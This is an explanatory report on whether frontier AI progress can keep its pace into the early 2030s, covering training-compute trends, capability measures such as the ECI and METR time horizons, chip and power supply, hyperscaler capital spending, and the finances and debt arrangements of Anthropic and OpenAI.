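# Can frontier AI keep advancing at its recent pace into the early 2030s? Compute costs, energy and scarce talent

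## What the pace of AI progress means and what drives it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. The handful of companies that build them, called frontier developers, run learning algorithms over vast amounts of text, code and other data on large clusters of specialised chips. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Developers have also spent more money, hired more researchers and found methods that get more out of each unit of computation. Over the same years the models have improved quickly. People disagree about whether that can continue into the early 2030s, partly because they are answering different questions.

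Continued AI progress could mean that inputs (money, chips, electricity, data, researchers) keep growing, that capabilities keep improving at the same rate, or that access to them widens. Each can happen without the others. Better methods could keep improving capabilities even if spending leveled off, or spending could keep rising but yield less improvement each year. If the frontier stopped advancing, existing capabilities would still get cheaper and reach more people, partly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The frontier could also advance quickly but remain limited to a few firms that could afford it.

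### How the inputs combine

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run, or runs, that produce a released model. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance: if a new method matches last year's model with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute puts the two together, and a second equation breaks physical compute down into money and what money buys:

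effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency since a base year

physical training compute = spending on the run × compute per dollar

Training compute is spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so the yearly growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together, those imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold rate that Epoch measures directly (the trends cover different years, so the match is partly luck). Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows 15.6-fold a year. If spending froze and nothing else changed, that rate would drop to about 4.5-fold.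 Over three years, effective compute would then grow about 90-fold instead of 3,800-fold.

The equations hold by definition, so they cannot show what causes what, and their terms depend on each other. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips and cost money, so a freeze in spending would probably slow efficiency gains too. The remaining inputs work through the same terms. Chip factories and power supplies limit how much compute a budget can buy, and how soon. The supply of data limits how much compute a training run can use well, and researchers, human or artificial, raise algorithmic efficiency. The equations also leave out capability, so people have to measure how much better a model gets when its effective compute grows tenfold.

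### Training runs, experiments and inference

The FLOP count of a released model covers only part of its developer's computing. The final training run usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Before that run, researchers test ideas in many smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. R&D compute is the total computing used for this earlier work and the final run.

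Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It competes with research for chips, because many of the same chips can do either job, but revenue from inference also funds research. Inference can also raise capability directly, because reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, tend to do better when they compute for longer.

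For these reasons, the world's stock of AI chips is a poor guide to the size of the next training run. Analysts count that stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at its rated peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, counting everything they used it for.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

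Capability has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) constructs one from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with scored answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it joins nearly 40 of them using a statistical model akin to item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. A model rates as more capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. In a typical model of this family,

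expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty. The fitting procedure estimates all of these numbers at once. When every new model aces an old benchmark, that benchmark stops telling them apart, but harder tests that share some models with it carry the scale upward. Epoch pins the scale at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

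The top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The individual scores that Epoch AI publishes fit this picture. Among non-reasoning models the record went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models started at about the same height, with o1-mini at 137, and reached 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The timing and size of the speed-up depend on the method, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a single break in the trend of top scores and placed it in April 2024, some months before o1-mini, with growth 90% faster afterwards. Single releases tell little either way. The 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, or over five months of progress at the current rate. (Epoch changed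 its statistical method in November 2026, partly to get better estimates of this uncertainty.)

A bigger difficulty is knowing what a point on the ECI means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. He thinks benchmarks can rank models fairly well but cannot establish how much better one is than another. If he is right, the ECI's straight line does not show whether ability itself is growing steadily, accelerating or slowing. Comparing the rates of two periods is somewhat safer than interpreting the rate itself, but it also assumes that a one-point gain at 160 represents about as much improvement as one at 130.

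The index also leaves out cost. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more inference computation on each answer, score two or three points above the standard versions released on the same day. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about two months of frontier progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on less clearly defined work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

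### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by how long tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

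The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

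*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Ten months earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had given a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, or a little under fourfold growth a year, and 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold.

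Some of that apparent acceleration may come from changes in the test. When METR moved from its original set of tasks to version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Measurement also gets harder as models approach the longest tasks in the set. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cited one model with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars.

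The ECI and the time horizon imply similar rates of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. With the ECI rising 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both measures rely on problems with checkable answers.

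The time horizon is most open to criticism on how well it reflects real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks can all be scored by a computer, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits and adds that its human testers start each task without background, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours but an experienced colleague perhaps much less.

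Data from inside the companies give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A crude curve through those numbers puts the 50% horizon at a little under one hour in March and a little above two in October, which would mean it doubled about every five months. The October horizon is far below METR's 27 hours, but the growth is only somewhat slower. Naam is more pessimistic because he requires 80% success. He estimates that agents reach that only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He grants that unfamiliarity with the task could account for up to a tenfold difference, but that still leaves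 a factor of three or four, which he finds has been growing.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters a good deal for a forecast of AI research, because choosing what to investigate is part of that research.

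### Where forecasters disagree

Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute, training costs and data-centre power to continue through 2030.

Others argue that compute growth must slow late in the decade. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute used in a training run grows fivefold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold, so a training run takes up twice as large a share of it every year. A related argument is that reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast only while it used little of the total compute. On those grounds, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

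Others believe that AI-performed research will more than offset the physical limits by raising algorithmic efficiency faster than people could. The best evidence for this view so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

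Finally, some expect efficiency gains to make the largest budgets matter less, because a developer can match a leading model's capability a year or two later at a fraction of the cost. That could happen whether or not progress at the frontier slows.

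## How long training compute can keep growing at its recent rate

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for the most notable AI systems of all kinds has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters of chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, and better chips account for the rest.

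It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the trend has held since early 2025. Developers of closed models, which keep their parameters private, seldom publish their training compute, and Josh You warns in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on these models are limited after early 2025. Epoch's summary of its findings still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had held, the largest run a year later would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no public data confirm a run of that size. Most evidence about 2026 is indirect and comes from things outsiders can count, such as chip sales and data centres.

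### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, its estimate at the time, through 2030. It concluded that developers could probably carry out runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. (GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2 by about the same ratio.) For each physical constraint, the researchers estimated the largest run that conditions in 2030 would allow:

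| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, single campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, data centres spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

They expected electricity to run short first and chip manufacturing second. Their ranges for electricity, chips and data all start below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so any of the three could keep training runs below that size. They also left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. Starting from Grok 4's compute, a developer would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 if it grew fourfold.

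A year later, *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, extrapolated the trend and reached a similar estimate of about 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest training runs by 2030. The report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, but 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the projection is precise only to within a factor of several. Epoch found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop compute from growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, and it considered investment the largest uncertainty. Companies' spending plans at the time were consistent with the trend continuing until 2028.

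However, Epoch expected the world's installed AI computing capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year, according to a footnote in *AI in 2030*. It did not think this would hold training back yet, because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of that capacity while it was in progress. But if training compute grows fourfold a year and runs stay the same length, a frontier run would need 40% of the world's capacity after five years. With fivefold growth, it would need more than all of it. Capacity has grown faster than Epoch expected, tripling in 2025. If it keeps tripling every year, a frontier run would need between 10% and 32% of it after five years, which is still a lot for one company when several rivals are attempting the same thing.

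### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Josh You applies similar reasoning to a developer's total compute, including its experiments and inference. He starts with the share of the world's computing capacity that the leading companies use. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. He estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating capacity.

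Later figures support this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18% of the 16 million, and all five for 38%. Some of these estimates are rough. DeepMind's 90% interval, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know exactly how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

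The leading developers' compute has also grown faster than the world's. OpenAI, the only one to have disclosed its power capacity over time, had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a tripling of power meant roughly a quadrupling of compute, or 17-fold growth in two years. The world's stock only tripled in 2025. OpenAI outgrew it by taking a larger share, and nobody can do that indefinitely:

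share after *t* years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^*t*

In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year and passes 80% in just under five years.

The world's stock of computing power may not keep tripling, though. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips have recently grown much faster, doubling in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

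If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will gradually slow to that rate. The table below shows the share of the stock that OpenAI and Anthropic would need to keep quadrupling their compute. The middle column uses Josh You's assumption, and the right-hand column starts from 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in 2025.

| End of year | World stock triples each year | Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year |
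|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 74% |
| 2029 | 63% | more than 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |

The slower sales growth brings the 80% mark forward from late 2030 to early 2029. The two companies would probably reach a limit sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and long-term contracts tie up much of the rest. If the two can get no more than half of the world's AI compute, they reach the limit in early 2028 in the right-hand column and a year later in the middle one. But companies sometimes rent compute to each other. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

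So far the two companies show little sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's plans for later years suggest slower growth. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's data centres, puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. If compute per watt improves by a third each year, as it did for OpenAI, Anthropic's compute would grow about 2.5-fold in 2027 and a little over twofold in 2028. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the company can still sign more contracts for those years. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Elon Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, although no such contract is public.

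A developer whose total compute is growing more slowly can keep its training runs growing quickly for a while by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, which is similar to OpenAI's share. If a company's R&D compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its largest run grows fivefold, the run's share doubles every year, rising from 12% to about half in two years. Another year at that rate would leave little compute for experiments.

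### What it would cost to continue

Once the leading developers have taken all the share they can get, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its output of computing power each year. Better chips, at 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year, would supply part of that, and spending would have to supply the rest:

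growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar = 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

Josh You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) in 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects a similar sum for the hyperscalers, the very large data-centre owners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet: $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. From $1 trillion, the annual bill would rise as follows:

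| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly growth in spending | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.7-fold | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 3-fold | 2.0-fold | $2.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 1.49-fold | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

If world output is about $110 trillion in 2026 and grows 3% a year after inflation, $19 trillion would be roughly 16% of it in 2030, and more than half of US output. The 2.5-fold row is close to the industry's recent pace, since hyperscalers have raised capital expenditure by about 70% a year and compute per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Even that pace would take nearly 4% of world output by 2030, which companies would have to fund from revenue or borrowing.

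The rate at which chips improve is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year for performance per dollar, which puts the 2030 figure for fourfold growth between $14 trillion and $25 trillion. The improvement is also uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Lowering the starting figure, the industry's 2027 spending, to $500 billion would delay reaching each sum in the top row by only about eight months.

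The calculation understates the bill for two reasons. It assumes that all capital expenditure becomes more productive as fast as chips do, but a dollar spent on buildings or transformers does not buy 49% more each year. It also assumes that buyers do not bid up prices, but hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, when compute was scarce.

Josh You concludes that spending could keep up only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Some economists take that possibility seriously. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified model of the economy in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of AI investment then rises quickly to more than a tenth of world output. In that case, $19 trillion might be a sensible investment. But investors would have to commit much of the money before growth accelerated, and Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubt that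 they would do so. They call the same model's result dubious because it implies that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Edelman and Ho argued in September 2025 that growth in compute depends on time as well as money. Because returns are uncertain, they expect investors to pay for one round of capacity at a time and look at earnings from the resulting products before deciding on the next. A company's lead time, the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it, therefore limits how often it can scale up. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger.

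By their estimates, renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. An investment of $10–30 billion requires a very large site and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. Around $300 billion, existing chip factories may no longer be enough, and a new one takes four to five years. Across the whole range, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. At the time of these estimates, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits add up over successive investments and delay the date to about 2035.

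Current building times roughly match the middle of that scale. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Building times for an earlier set of sites that it tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. The full lead time is longer, because Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun. By then a company has usually spent months finding a site and arranging power.

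OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of only 20–30 megawatts to use while gigawatt projects are delayed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). The record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects new sites to bring the record back to trend by early 2028.

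That return to trend does not fit the argument well, and neither does some other evidence from 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before, whereas Edelman and Ho had assumed 2.2-fold growth. Anthropic's commitments for 2027 and 2028 also suggest that companies do not wait for one round to pay off before ordering the next. When projects overlap like this, a two-year building time delays each one but does not necessarily slow total growth.

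Edelman and Ho allowed for some of this, noting that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and that the true effect might be half their estimate. Their case is stronger for chip factories, which are harder to build ahead of demand. The owner of a factory meant to supply chips in 2031 must decide to build it in 2026 or 2027, when it cannot know whether customers will want to spend $1 trillion or $5 trillion a year.

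### If spending levels off

Josh You points out that the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising, because companies would add new chips each year to the ones they already had. Suppose sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, and spending then stays flat while chips continue to improve 1.49-fold a year. If few chips wear out, the world's stock of computing power grows 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030. That is about fivefold over three years, compared with 64-fold if it quadrupled annually. Retiring old chips would make little difference at first, because chips sold before 2026 would make up only about 15% of the stock at the end of 2027.

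A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase which recently took six years would take 20 to 25. This would reduce growth from the recent fivefold a year to about 1.5- to 1.7-fold, close to what flat spending would allow once developers could no longer increase their share. A tenfold increase in training compute would then take four to six years, compared with 17 months at the recent rate.

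## Who pays for the compute

Whether spending keeps rising depends on who will supply the money. People and businesses pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes. The developers rent most of their computing capacity from hyperscalers and smaller cloud firms. Those firms buy chips from Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers and install them in data centres they own or lease.

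In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Google Cloud reported an operating margin of 36% for the third quarter, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), and Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported 39% (Amazon, 2026). If Anthropic's suppliers earned similar margins, they would keep about 20 of the 55 cents as operating profit. The other 35 would cover their costs, mainly depreciation of chips and buildings. The reported margins cover all of each cloud's services, and margins on AI work alone may differ.

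Companies pay for data centres well before they receive most of the income from them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, while customers pay to use it over many years. Hyperscalers used to cover the gap with profits from advertising, retail and software, but they now also need money from lenders and shareholders.

### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

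Hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $416 billion in 2025, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026. Spending through the third quarter supports that figure. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $330 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports another $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. If the five spend the same amount in the fourth quarter, their total for the year will be $790 billion.

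Vanguard's consensus of analysts' estimates for capital spending in 2027 is about $1.1 trillion. Bank of America's estimate is as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The consensus then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, which would mean that spending levels off almost immediately. Analysts' record is a reason to doubt this, since their estimates of the five companies' 2027 capital spending have risen by an average of 183% since they were first made, as Mint reports, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Analysts probably extend their latest figure to later years because they know little about those years.

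### Free cash flow turns negative

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. According to a July 2026 Reuters analysis carried by CNA, analysts expected yearly operating cash flow at the five hyperscalers to rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, and yearly capex by about $534 billion. That is $1.57 of added capex for each added dollar of operating cash flow. Capex estimates have since risen, and the increase is about $680 billion with Vanguard's figures. The ratio would then be about two to one if expected cash flow had not changed.

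Epoch AI found that capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, and that combined capex would overtake combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends, Alphabet's capex would overtake its operating cash flow in early 2027, and Meta's would do so in the third quarter of 2027. Both companies reached that point in the third quarter of 2026. The capex plans below come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis.

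| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over the year to September |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | about −$9 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $140 billion | negative in the third quarter |
| Oracle | $92.5 billion (year to May 2027) | about −$24 billion in the year to May 2026 |

All five are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip or building over its working life. Amazon had its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter as the negative cash flow. Profits will come under pressure later, as depreciation on this year's purchases builds up.

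To cover the difference, the five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. They have also sold shares, which such profitable technology companies seldom need to do. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in October. Investors have provided the money, but they have not been happy about it. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% the day after its third-quarter results, although its cloud revenue had doubled.

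### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Revenue has grown even faster than capex. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had reached $81 billion. OpenAI told investors that its own had reached $50 billion and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

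The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and pays Amazon for compute plus a share of the sale. For sales through a cloud provider, OpenAI has counted only its own share, which was 20% before 2026, and has not paid for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both companies used the same accounting rules.

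Anthropic's compute bill, growing fourfold a year to OpenAI's threefold, went from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Together with the documents for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November, that figure shows how its compute bill has moved against its revenue:

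| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 58% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting charge, because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company. In the third quarter, compute costs grew faster than revenue. That may only mean that new capacity arrived before customers were using all of it, but it interrupts the improvement lenders are counting on.

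About a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity serves paying customers, and the rest goes to research and training, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS' *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). If costs divide the same way, Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on compute to serve customers in the third quarter and brought in $17 billion in revenue. This is consistent with *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, in which Dwarkesh (2026) guesses that Anthropic keeps more than 80% of what it charges for using its Fable model. But PitchBook (2026) put the company's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. The estimates probably differ because they count different shares of the compute as a cost of serving customers.

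Some of Anthropic's revenue could disappear quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025 and that many large customers have no long-term contract. Growth now comes mostly from existing customers. Among 85,000 businesses whose payments the company Ramp tracks, about 45% were paying for Anthropic's services in July, and that share has barely risen since. But customers who were already paying in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

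Anthropic's obligations are much less flexible. At the end of September it had about $901 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). About $71 billion of that falls due within a year, which is less than its annualised revenue in October. The IPO and a sale of shares to suppliers raised about $105 billion for the company, excluding what its founders received for their own shares. So Anthropic can probably pay for the next year or two. Whether it can pay the remaining $830 billion depends on revenue it has not yet earned. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion, according to Parekh.

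### How Anthropic borrowed for chips and data centres

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Other companies, not Anthropic, borrowed this money against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

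The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by the asset manager Apollo, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. Lenders hand over the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive. The debt has three tranches, groups of lenders with different rights:

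| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Claim if payments stop | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | ahead of B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | ahead of B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

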